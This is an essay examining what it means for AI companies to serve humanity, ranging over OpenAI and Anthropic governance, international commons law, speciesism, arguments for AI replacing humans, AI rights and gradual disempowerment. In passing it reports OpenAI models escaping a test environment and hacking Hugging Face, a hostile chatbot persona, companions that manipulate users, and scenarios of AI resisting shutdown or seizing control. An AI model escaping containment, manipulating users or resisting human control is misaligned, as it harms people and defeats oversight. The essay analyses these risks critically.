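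OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. This clause is harder to dismiss as self-serving than the charter's other promises. Keeping it could cost OpenAI's investors a fortune, so we could learn a good deal about those other promises from whether the company keeps this one.

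OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Fortune (2026), which reviewed OpenAI's filings, quotes an early statement that it would benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and later wanted to change its structure again. A law article, *Public Benefit and Private Profit* (2025), summarises OpenAI's position as a claim that the public good requires more private profit than the tax rules for charities allow. Marx and Engels taught their readers to distrust this sort of argument. It may still be correct, since training advanced AI costs billions of dollars and few donors can give that much.

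According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI first proposed that its nonprofit should stop overseeing the business. After the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors, and a safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model. The company must also report publicly each year on its progress towards the mission, and the nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the mission.

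The strongest term says that on safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On other matters they may weigh both. So the rule would probably not apply if OpenAI had to choose between higher profits and cheaper access for poor countries, although that choice has a lot to do with whether AGI benefits everyone.

### Who can enforce the mission

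In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice notes that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", so an official elected in a state of about a million people legally represents eight billion people.

The officials involved also had narrower groups in mind. California's attorney general signed the memorandum on behalf of the people of California. The memorandum opens with several paragraphs about the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to the state, and it requires notice before the company or the nonprofit moves its headquarters elsewhere. In *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), the office of Senator Chris Coons praised the deal for leaving control with a nonprofit that focuses on "Americans' best interests".

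These officials may still protect people in other countries. If the safety committee stops a dangerous model, a family in Nairobi is safer too. But people's interests diverge on some questions, such as where OpenAI pays its taxes. An attorney general who always put humanity first on such questions might not win the next election in California.

Members of the public have even less power. *AI Governance*, a post on the investment firm Variant's blog, points out that the people a public benefit corporation is meant to serve have no standing to sue it. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue to make directors consider the public purpose, but only if they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

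In 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose. He had helped to found it and had given it $38 million, according to The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* reports that OpenAI's lawyers denied any binding agreement to remain purely a nonprofit and argued that developing advanced AI required vast funding. On 18 May 2026 a jury of nine found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. The Decoder (2026) notes that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit, so they never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

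The case isn't over. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language commentary covering events up to 10 August 2026, reports that Musk had asked for a separate final judgment so that he could appeal at once, but the court had not issued one and he had not filed a notice of appeal. His unfair competition claims were continuing alongside mediation. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI's stated duty to humanity binds it.

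Musk also owns a rival AI business. In a letter of 15 May 2025 to California's attorney general, OpenAI complained that its most powerful detractors "stand to massively profit if OpenAI falters". Each side has accused the other of presenting a private interest as the public's. Both may be right, but their motives are weak evidence of whether the radiologist will be better off.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The state alleges that this was foreseeable and that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the suit relies on public nuisance and unfair business practices law. The state could have used that law against a company whether or not it had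 ever mentioned humanity.

### Whether the mission changes what companies do

Lévesque argues that AI companies "ultimately move to the beat of the market" because they constantly need to raise money. De Brún and Satija call public benefit status a "mirage of altruism" that helps companies avoid regulation. When OpenAI restructured, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted another critic, Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

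Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, has since reported testimony from the Musk trial by Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. Kolter said the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and had met no resistance. This makes it hard to argue that the nonprofit never constrains the company, though outsiders don't know how long the delays were or what the company gave up as a result.

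But the coalition also found no public sign that the nonprofit has dedicated staff to oversee the company, and it noted that the committee's members work part-time. *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical review, counts only two of the nonprofit's eleven directors who don't also sit on the company's board, so the other nine are supposed to supervise themselves. The two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety and joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for a second such director.

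OpenAI replies that commercial success pays for the mission. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), its chair, Bret Taylor, valued the nonprofit's stake in the company at about $130 billion, and by September 2026 Not For Private Gain put it close to $200 billion. That could pay for a great deal of medicine. But because the nonprofit gets richer when the company does, its directors would have a reason to hesitate before halting a profitable model, even if none of them owned shares.

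Anthropic chose a different safeguard. Its legal purpose is to develop advanced AI for the "long-term benefit of humanity", and Willison (2026) found that an earlier version, from 2021, referred to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five people with no financial stake in the company, who choose a growing share of its directors and eventually a majority. Anthropic argues that this helps keep its governance in line with its mission.

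In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, and that the company calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a critical column in the Los Angeles Times, adds that Anthropic warns investors it may not achieve its purpose. The company declined to comment, citing the rules on what it may say before a share sale. The warning is weak evidence of bad faith, because a prospectus has to disclose risks and nobody could honestly guarantee success.

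These arrangements address the worry that investors will dictate what counts as good for humanity, but they do little about Wynter's worry. A few founders and trustees could be free of financial pressure and still picture humanity as people much like themselves. Someone in Burundi has no way to replace them or make them listen.

### Humankind as an owner in international law

Governments made similar promises in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, agreeing to explore and use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries" and calling this "the province of all mankind". The treaty bars countries from claiming the Moon as territory, but it didn't create any body to decide what benefits mankind or to share out the proceeds, so each government judges for itself. In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own minerals they extract in space. The Moon Agreement of 1979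 would have led to rules for sharing such benefits, but fewer than twenty countries have joined it.

Governments went much further with the deep seabed. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed treating it as the common heritage of mankind, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea adopted the idea in 1982. Under the convention, rights to the minerals belong to "mankind as a whole, on whose behalf the Authority shall act". The Authority is the International Seabed Authority, whose members, about 170 in all, sit in its assembly. A council of 36 approves contracts, and some of its seats are reserved for the biggest consumers and exporters of the minerals, the biggest investors, and developing countries.

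The Authority therefore represents mankind and may be able to sue on its behalf. In 2011 the international judges who deal with seabed disputes said that this role might entitle the Authority to claim compensation for environmental damage. No one outside the United States can count on similar representation in OpenAI's case. But the Authority's members are states, and each has an equal vote in the assembly even if its government ignores its own citizens.

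The convention also requires the Authority to share financial benefits fairly, with special attention to developing countries. By the end of 2025 no company had started commercial mining under its rules, so there was no mining revenue to share. Fees paid by companies had helped cover the Authority's costs.

Another provision was meant to give poor countries a share of the sites themselves. To explore for metal-bearing nodules, a company from a rich country normally has to propose an area big enough for two mines of equal estimated value. The Authority then chooses one part to reserve for developing countries or for a mining enterprise of its own. Because the company doesn't know which part it will keep, it has a reason to divide the area honestly. Yet a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, gained access to reserved areas through subsidiaries that Nauru and Tonga sponsor. Both countries expect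 payments if mining goes ahead, but most of the profit would go to the firm's shareholders.

In April 2025 the same firm applied to the United States for permission to mine in international waters. The United States has never joined the convention, even though the other countries amended its mining rules in 1994 to meet American objections and guaranteed the United States a seat on the council if it joined. The Authority's secretary-general protested that no state may license such mining alone. The American government replied that it isn't bound by a treaty it never accepted, and began processing the application.

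## Whether humanity is itself an interest group

The Law of the Sea convention gives the minerals of the deep seabed to mankind, but other animals live there. Scientists have found deep-sea octopuses guarding their eggs on sponge stalks attached to metal-bearing nodules. The convention requires the International Seabed Authority to protect marine life, but it gives no other animal a share in the minerals. If an octopus can have interests, "the interests of mankind" are the interests of one party to a conflict, and humans also run the Authority that decides the outcome.

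Arthur Bentley thought that any group in politics faces another group. Humanity rarely acts together, so it isn't an interest group in the strict sense, but its gains may still come at the expense of other beings.

Human interests would be no less real if humanity were itself an interest group, because a starving person is badly off whatever other beings exist. How much human interests should weigh against those of other beings is a separate question. Suppose that keeping hens in cages makes eggs cheaper and leaves every human better off than a ban on cages would. Allowing cages rather than banning them would then be in the common interest of humans, but it could still be wrong because of what cages do to the hens.

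### Equal consideration of interests

In *Animal Liberation* (1975), the Australian philosopher Peter Singer argued that similar interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them. He popularised the word "speciesism" for giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species, and compared this to racism and sexism.

Equal consideration doesn't require equal treatment. A pig has no interest in voting, so denying it a vote doesn't wrong it. A slap that hurts a baby may barely bother a horse, so the baby has more at stake. But if a harder blow causes the horse as much pain as the slap causes the baby, Singer thinks the two pains matter equally.

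Singer allows that some mental abilities affect how serious a killing is. He and Helga Kuhse argued that killing a human is usually more serious than killing another animal because humans have greater self-awareness, rationality, moral sense or autonomy. They call beings with such abilities "persons". They apply this test to individuals, so a newborn baby may fail it and a chimpanzee may pass. An AI system could also pass if it were really aware of itself.

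### Williams's defence of the human prejudice

The English philosopher Bernard Williams rejected the comparison with racism in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He began with an old assumption that humans have some definite degree of importance in the universe. Renaissance writers who celebrated human dignity thought humans were very important. Martin Luther thought humans were wretched but that their condition was a central concern to God. Williams suspected that even Bertrand Russell, who wrote gloomily about the smallness of the earth, was rating humanity very low on the same scale. Williams denied that any such scale exists. If there is no cosmic point of view, human activities can't be judged important or unimportant from it.

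People who favour humans may believe only that humans are more important *to us*, not that they are more important from an impartial point of view.

A racist could give a similar reason for favouring his own race. Williams replied that when racists and sexists had to justify themselves, they seldom stopped at "he's black" or "she's a woman". They claimed that black people or women were less intelligent or less moral, and these false claims helped to sustain racism and sexism. People who hurry to rescue strangers from a burning building don't need a theory of human superiority, because "there are human beings in there" is already their reason. Williams admitted that this doesn't prove they are free of prejudice, since a critic could say it shows how deep the prejudice goes.

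Williams also thought that favouring humans differs from sexism because women can speak for themselves. He argued that a man who thinks the only question about women is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, whereas with other animals that is the only question there could be. This part of his defence has aged less well than the rest, because humans are no longer the only ones who can present an argument. Chatbots can too, although their fluency doesn't prove that they have interests.

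Williams asked his critics why self-awareness should count morally if being human doesn't. If the reason is that we value self-awareness, we also value human beings. If the reason is that the universe is simply better with self-aware creatures in it, the critics are relying on the cosmic scale again.

Singer, a utilitarian, answers differently because he thinks that what ultimately matters is how well or badly lives go for those who live them. Utilitarians sometimes imagine an impartial observer who takes in everyone's suffering equally. Williams thought they had never considered what this would be like. He called it "an ultimate horror, an unendurable nightmare", and said that anyone really guided by it would destroy the planet. He still regarded sympathy for animals as part of a humane outlook, and he wasn't defending cruelty to them.

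Finally, Williams imagined visitors from space. We would defend ourselves if they came to kill us, but he supposed instead that they were benevolent, fair-minded and better than us at running peaceful societies. They conclude that human cultures cause too much trouble and offer to painlessly remove some of our peculiarities. Some humans collaborate, while others resist under the slogan "Defend humanity". The resisters appeal to loyalty to their species. Williams thought people already rely on this loyalty whenever they give someone special consideration for being human, but rarely need to mention it because no other species can appeal to a loyalty of its own.

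The visitors might even conclude that the universe would be better without us. Williams thought that people who accept only impartial principles might have to agree, and that if they hesitated, they couldn't be sure, by their own standards, that their hesitation wasn't another prejudice. He ended by asking which side the reader was on. He was willing to treat humanity as one side in a dispute and saw nothing shameful in taking that side.

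### Replies to Williams

Singer answered in 2009 that he was on "the side that does what is right", as Christopher Grau (2016) reports in *A Sensible Speciesism?* He thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would find it necessary to remove humanity. But Singer said that if the judge were right, people should reject their tribal instinct to resist.

Singer also complained that Williams had described an observer who cares only about suffering. Singer's observer would also count pleasures and satisfied desires, and only an extreme pessimist would expect such an observer to destroy the planet. Grau thinks Williams meant his objection to cover every version of the observer, because no amount of joy could console someone who truly felt all the world's pain. He compares this to Dostoevsky's Alyosha Karamazov, who refuses to create a happy world if it requires torturing one child.

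Singer's argument is stronger than Williams's. Williams was right that people can't care equally about all suffering and stay sane, but they can give it equal weight in a decision without feeling it all. A health minister dividing a budget between cancer and dementia, for example, doesn't need to feel every patient's pain, and would probably do the job worse if she did.

In a 2010 essay, the bioethicist Julian Savulescu objected that the contrast with racism describes only how racists happen to behave. A racist could treat race as a reason in itself, without holding any theory about intelligence. Savulescu also called species membership arbitrary, since it comes down to genes or the ability to interbreed. He thought we probably wouldn't care if half the people we know turned out to be made of silicon. He inferred that we really value the characteristics of persons, and cited doctors who disconnect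 the feeding tubes of patients in a persistent vegetative state.

Grau replies that the moral idea of a human being is an everyday one, much older than genetics, and that our silicon neighbours would still count as human in that sense. He adds that disconnecting a feeding tube is far from clear proof that nobody values the patient's life. He also cites the American philosopher Cora Diamond, who pointed out in *Eating Meat and Eating People* (1978) that we don't eat our dead. Someone killed in a car crash can no longer suffer or reason, yet nobody thinks of eating the body. Diamond was a vegetarian, and she thought that arguments based only on animals' capacities missed what it means to see an animal as a fellow creature.

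Her example shows that people value one another in ways that suffering and mental ability don't explain, but it can't show that they are right to. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, whom Grau quotes, asks whether such practices challenge the theory or the reverse. Grau's reply also makes the boundary around humanity less firm. If silicon neighbours would count as human because of the life we share with them, an AI system that lived among people long enough might come to count too.

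Savulescu allowed that people might resist the alien visitors out of self-interest, even against their moral duty. Grau replied that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether an impartial moralist could morally justify resistance.

Williams shows that loyalty to humanity is coherent and needn't rest on a mistake about the universe, but he leaves open how much it justifies. He compares it to ethnic loyalty and acknowledges that people often back such loyalties with lies and violence. A mother may buy shoes for her own child before giving to charity, but she may not steal them from another child. Similarly, a firefighter can rescue a person before a dog without thinking that slightly cheaper eggs justify keeping hens in cages. Grau himself finds the arguments against factory farming "utterly convincing".

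### When AI minds would outweigh people

Under total utilitarianism, the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being, whoever has it. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick objected that a "utility monster" might turn resources into well-being so efficiently that the total would be highest if it got everything. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have since argued that some AI systems could be utility monsters, because they might be cheap to produce and might experience hundreds of years of life in a short time.

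Nobody knows whether AI systems can have well-being. *Group prioritarianism* (Frank Hong, 2024) sets that uncertainty aside and assumes that the resources for one happy human life could instead support ten AIs, each with 100 times as much well-being. Suppose a community has enough resources for 100 human lives, each with a well-being of 1.

| | Humans | AIs | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only humans | 100 | 0 | 100 |
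| Half the resources each | 50 | 500 | 50,050 |
| Only AIs | 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

If a human's well-being counts as 1 and an AI's as 100, replacing one human with ten AIs adds 10 × 100 − 1 = 999 to total well-being, so the total is highest with no humans left. This can happen even if each AI is worse off than a human. If the resources that support one human could instead support 10,000 AIs, each with a tenth of a human's well-being, replacing that human would also add 10,000 × 0.1 − 1 = 999.

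Many other rules give the same result. Average well-being also rises with each replacement. Prioritarians give extra weight to people who are worse off, for example by adding the square roots of everyone's well-being. On that rule a human contributes 1 and the ten AIs contribute 10 × √100 = 100. Some philosophers hold that one future is better than another only if it is better for someone who exists in both. They can deny that filling the future with AIs instead of humans would be an improvement, but they can't say it would be worse.

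The humans in this example have as much interest in living as anyone else. Total utilitarians count that interest in full but conclude that other interests outweigh it.

### Keeping a share for humanity

Hong accepts that rights, or values other than well-being, might rule out replacing humanity. But he wants an argument that could also persuade people who judge outcomes only by well-being. His proposal, Group Prioritarianism, gives priority to worse-off groups rather than worse-off individuals. He adds up the well-being within each group and gives less weight to further gains as the group's total grows.

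With a square root as the function, let humans receive x% of all resources and AIs y%, where x + y = 100. The value of the outcome is:

√(1,000 × y) + √x

This is highest when y is 1,000 times x, which gives humanity about 0.1%. With a logarithm instead of a square root, the AIs' greater efficiency doesn't affect the best division, and each group gets half. Humanity doesn't have to be a single subject for either calculation to work, because Hong measures its well-being by adding up its members' well-being.

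Even 0.1% could be a lot, since in a galaxy of 100 billion stars it would be 100 million of them. But the square-root version barely protects humanity. The best division has a value of about 316.4, while giving everything to the AIs has a value of 316.2. If looking after humans wasted another 0.1% of all resources, replacing them would be just as good. Hong also doesn't offer a way to choose between the square root and the logarithm, although humanity's share depends heavily on the choice.

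The theory has other problems, many of which Hong discusses himself. One is how to decide which groups count. If each individual is a separate group, the theory turns back into ordinary prioritarianism, and if humans and AIs form one group, it again favours replacement. Hong suggests that a grouping matters when it helps explain large differences in well-being, but he leaves the full account for later and says it must draw on our judgements about who should get what. A critic who doubts that humanity deserves a share is unlikely to accept those judgements.

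Past members of a group also count. Suppose Asim, who is Egyptian, and Brandon, who isn't, are equally well off, and someone has a chocolate bar to give away. If a golden age in ancient Egypt raised the Egyptians' total above that of Brandon's group, the bar should go to Brandon. Hong accepts this because he thinks the same sensitivity to history helps justify reparations for past oppression.

A harder case involves a few extremely happy royals and a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. The vast population may have the larger total well-being because of its size. Hong's theory can then imply that it is better to add one more royal, with a life that is merely all right, than to double the well-being of everyone in the vast population. He says a different way of measuring a group's well-being might avoid this, but would bring problems of its own.

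Without a further rule, the theory would imply that people could improve the world just by creating new groups, for instance by mildly oppressing bald people until they count as one. Hong's rule is that outcomes containing different groups can't be ranked against each other, so creating a group through oppression makes the world neither better nor worse. For the same reason, the theory can't determine whether people should create very happy AIs. It implies only that once such AIs exist, a future in which humans survive beside them can be better than one in which humans die out.

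People who believe in rights have a simpler objection to replacement, which is that killing people for someone else's benefit violates their rights. That objection is less useful if humanity dwindles peacefully because people have fewer children while AIs multiply.

### People who welcome successors

Some people in AI don't want a share kept for humanity. Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. In a 2012 talk quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *God Is Dead So They Are Building a New One*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber described humanity as "a small stepping stone" towards greater complexity in the universe. The same newsletter quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of systems that learn by trial and error, as saying that "succession to AI is inevitable" and "need not be viewed as bad in any way". When asked about human extinction, Sutton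 replied that if humans were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK".

That last remark comes from *Suicidal Compassion*, an essay against successionism that AI Frontiers published in September 2026. It also quotes Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of accelerating AI, who thinks people should follow the "will of the universe".

Williams's argument works well against these claims. Successors might make the universe more complex or more intelligent, but saying that this makes it better, whether or not anyone benefits, requires a cosmic point of view. Inevitability wouldn't make succession good either. Everyone now alive will die, and this doesn't make their deaths good or give doctors a reason to stop work.

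A utilitarian can avoid the objection by saying that AI successors would have wonderful lives, which would be good for *them*. This reply works only if the AIs can be well or badly off. If they felt nothing and had no other kind of well-being, their total well-being would be zero, however many of them there were.

An AI Frontiers essay argues that utilitarians are more dangerous than people who simply admire intelligence, because they have more influence in AI companies and their motives sound kind. It cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who estimates that about 5% of AI professionals accept human extinction because they think AI will be fitter to survive, and about 10% because they think AI will be morally superior. The essay cites no survey to support these estimates. It also lists marriages, friendships and past jobs that link AI company staff to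 effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. These links are weak evidence of who would accept extinction, and the essay concedes that perhaps none of these people would.

Its better argument is about risk. Suppose voters decide to limit AI's power, and a developer believes this will prevent an enormous amount of AI well-being. The developer might release a system that could take control, hoping that humans would survive. On the numbers in the table above, a gamble with a 0.2% chance of the all-AI future and a 99.8% chance of leaving nobody has an expected total of 200, twice the total for the humans alone, so a strict total utilitarian would take it.

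The essay recommends Eigenism, the theory that we should care about others in proportion to how closely connected we are to them. This fits the way parents treat their children, but it may not protect humanity. A lonely person could be more closely connected to a chatbot than to a farmer in Burundi, so whether the theory protects humanity depends largely on what counts as a connection.

Letting AI systems run the world is different from letting them replace people, which would mean extinction. People might live comfortably under AI rule, as the forum commenter who compared humanity to the aristocracy expected. Mowshowitz's post *Being Against Handoverism* discusses plans for such a handover and finds no workable alternative except not building superintelligent AI. He reports that Jan Leike of Anthropic rejects the idea, and that Boaz Barak of OpenAI wants people to stay in control with the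 help of AI monitors.

### AI rights and human safety

On 30 October 2026 Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists at the Vatican that "machines are tools, not persons". He said that AI systems have no experiences and "do not feel joy or pain", according to Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*. Letters from Leo's *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons* traces this claim to his encyclical. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* reports that he also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm facing "a faceless entity".

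If AI systems feel nothing, they may have no interests to weigh against ours. But no existing test can confirm that they feel nothing, and the AI Frontiers essay notes that some experts take the possibility of AI sentience seriously. The Pope's worry about responsibility applies whether or not AI systems are sentient. Letters from Leo connects it with the case of Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot. If the chatbot were a legal person, the company behind it could try to shift the blame onto it. Lawmakers could prevent this by keeping the company liable too, much as employers are often liable for what their staff do.

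Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that giving AI a few rights would protect people. They consider systems at least as capable as humans, with goals that differ somewhat from ours, and don't assume that these systems are conscious. A company that owns a system sharing 40% of its goals would rather have one that shares 80%, so it has a reason to shut down or reprogram the first. The system then has a reason to resist, which gives humans a reason to strike first. The payoffs below are invented to illustrate the problem, and the humans' payoff comes first in each pair.

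| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets one point more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3.

A promise not to shut the AI down wouldn't help much, because humans could break it later. A peace treaty has a similar weakness, since the losing side couldn't sue after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. An AI might sell people a cancer cure in return for computing power. If such trade added 2 points to each side's payoff from peace, both would get 5, and neither would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. Each would still do better to attack if it expected an attack,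 so trade wouldn't remove the need for trust. But an AI with property would have something to lose, so the law could deter it with fines.

Salib and Goldstein admit that catastrophic conflict could still happen. If an attack on peaceful humans were worth 10 to the AI instead of 4, trade worth 5 wouldn't prevent it. Trade also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that even AIs that are better at everything may hire people for less valuable tasks, to save their own time for more valuable ones, but those jobs might not pay a living wage. Horses could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived, but farmers kept far fewer because the work no longer paid for the feed.

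Salib and Goldstein think AIs probably don't need political rights. People have a reason to agree, because an AI that had the right to vote and could copy itself a billion times might cast a billion votes.

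## Judging cultural change when culture shapes what people want

Reserving the vote for humans would protect people only if they kept voting for what is good for them. AI systems that write most of what people read, make most of their entertainment and keep them company could change what people want. People might then freely vote for a future that their grandparents would have dreaded, and it would be hard to say whether they had lost something or just changed their minds.

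In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) treat culture as one of three systems, along with the economy and the state, that people could slowly lose control of. They argue that all three now give people a good deal of what they want, partly because people steer them deliberately, as when they vote or choose what to buy, and partly because the systems depend on human workers, citizens and audiences. Once AI fills these roles better or more cheaply, organisations that still rely on people will tend to lose out to those that don't, and there will be less pressure on the systems to serve people. Loss of control over one system would also spread to the others, since companies that grow rich from AI could pay for laws and news coverage that favour them.

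This can happen without any AI plotting against people. In the mild version of the thesis, people stay rich and comfortable but have little say. In the extreme version, they can't get the land, energy or food they need, and humanity could die out.

### Ideas that need people

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, practices, values, art and media. They think of these as competing to spread, much as genes do. A recipe spreads because it feeds people well, and a chain letter because it frightens them. Ideas like these have always needed people to hold them and pass them on, so those that helped their communities tended to do well, and those that ruined their communities tended to disappear with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect whose members gave up sex, had several thousand followers in nineteenth-century America and now have only a handful.

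This limit is loose. It removes practices that destroy communities but can leave practices that make individuals miserable. Families in China bound their daughters' feet for centuries, and their communities survived. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the protection was never close to perfect.

AI could remove even this much, because AI systems can write, select and pass on ideas themselves. They could keep producing songs and sermons for an ideology that calls for people to stop having children, even after its last human believer had died. AI could also test new slogans and stories far faster than people learn to distrust them.

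An early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Kulveit and colleagues say the harm was small. Sydney also spread largely because people found it entertaining, so it still depended on humans to pass it on.

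### Whether people would keep culture in check

A forum post, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, agrees that AI removes an old limit on culture but doubts that the result would be so bad. If people still own most of the wealth, they remain the main customers for culture, even if AI makes all of it. The post expects some people to fall for content that exploits their weaknesses, but to visibly do badly and lose status as a result. It expects the next generation to copy others who choose things that help them flourish. The post argues that the thesis is convincing only if AI systems don't do what people want or a few humans take power from the rest.

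A commenter objects that this treats people's tastes as fixed, when culture largely produces them, so whoever makes most of the culture will also shape what customers ask for. The commenter points to anonymous social media accounts whose owners have almost no money but influence what Elon Musk thinks. The post's defender answers that humans will own the AI systems that make the culture, and that Musk remains very productive whatever he reads.

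Another commenter recalls that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, even though he mocked people like them, because few other writers were as witty. If AI makes witty writing cheap, people who want humans to stay in charge might need only a small share of the money to produce writing as entertaining as their opponents'.

Copying those who flourish works only if people can see who is flourishing. Smokers, for example, looked glamorous for decades before they developed lung disease. Copying also works less well if the culture changes what people count as doing well. If most people come to see a life spent with AI companions as enviable, they will copy it even if it harms them.

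Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that in gradual scenarios every feedback loop makes things worse and hardly anyone fights back as society slides towards catastrophe. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička expects similar movements to grow, with people whose jobs depend on AI on one side and people who have lost work or independence on the other. He also expects different political systems to adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a uniform global decline less likely.

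He is probably right that people will fight over jobs, but the weavers knew they were losing their wages. When a culture shapes what people want and then satisfies those wants, they may not feel that they have lost anything. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, calls this the "reflexivity problem" and concludes that people may not resist cultural disempowerment, because it alters the values they would need to object.

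### When each culture approves of itself

This problem also affects how Kulveit and colleagues define "alignment". In a footnote, they define it as how far a system satisfies what humans want. They admit in a later footnote that culture shapes what humans want, and that many past societies would have found the modern Western ideal of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. They reply that we can still study how different cultures affect human welfare.

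On the first definition, a culture could become perfectly aligned if it led people to want whatever it already provides. To call this a failure, Kulveit and colleagues have to rely on welfare, meaning what is good for people rather than what they want. That is reasonable, but they don't say what welfare consists of, and the argument about culture depends on the answer.

Suppose a town of 1,000 people can afford either a choir for residents to sing in or an AI service that composes music for each listener. Whichever the town pays for, people will grow used to it, and in ten years 800 of them will prefer it to the alternative. Counting satisfied preferences therefore gives a tie. Going by what people prefer today would only favour whichever kind of music they happened to hear first.

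A useful standard must therefore yield the same judgment whether or not people have already come to favor the change. It needn't be free of all cultural influence, which is impossible because everyone who proposes a standard has been shaped by a culture. For example, a successful advertising campaign may change whether people like smoking, but it won't change whether smoking causes lung cancer.

### Three people with the same preference

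To see how the possible standards differ, imagine three people who say they prefer an AI companion to human company. The first is a housebound widow who has outlived her friends. The second is a student who gave up on meeting people after several painful rejections. The third is a salesman who had plenty of friends until he started using a companion that acts hurt whenever he logs off.

If present preferences are the standard, all three are doing well. This standard has the advantage of treating them as adults who know their own lives. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) reports interviews with young adults in romantic relationships with AI, most of whom also thought the effect on them was positive. One woman said her companion helped her take her medication regularly. A man stopped taking his anxiety medication and gave up therapy after his companion helped him manage stress. Whether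 that was wise depends on his health, so his feelings about the companion aren't enough to judge it.

*The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in relationships with AI companions, concludes that the same system intensifies whatever emotional state a user is already in, which helps some users and harms others. A single verdict on AI companions is therefore unlikely to be right.

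Informed preferences are what people would want if they knew the relevant facts, and experiments can supply some of those facts. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of a language model by adjusting its internal activity. The versions' behavior ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation, for comparison.

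People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale after the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging after the twentieth. Yet people who used the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and by the end of the month they were more inclined to seek AI companionship. The warm versions made no detectable difference to their emotional or social health. In 23% of participants, desire for the AI grew while enjoyment of it fell. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one.

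The salesman might well want a colder companion if he knew this. The widow can learn much less from the results, because the participants were ordinary adults having short conversations that researchers assigned, and few were as isolated as she is.

Information corrects mistakes, but it also has limits as a remedy. The student can read that friendship makes people happy, but he may not know what it would be like for him until he has a close friend, and by then his tastes will have changed. Someone who had spent ten years with friends and someone who had spent ten years with an AI could know all the same facts and still want different things, and we couldn't use those facts to decide which upbringing to trust.

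### Sour grapes and real interests

In *Sour Grapes*, the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster examines where preferences come from. He starts with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A process the fox is unaware of fits his desires to what he can get, whereas a Buddhist might choose to stop wanting the grapes. Elster uses this to criticize the utilitarian idea that we should satisfy people's desires. If desires adapted without limit, anything we did would satisfy them, and the theory couldn't tell us what to do.

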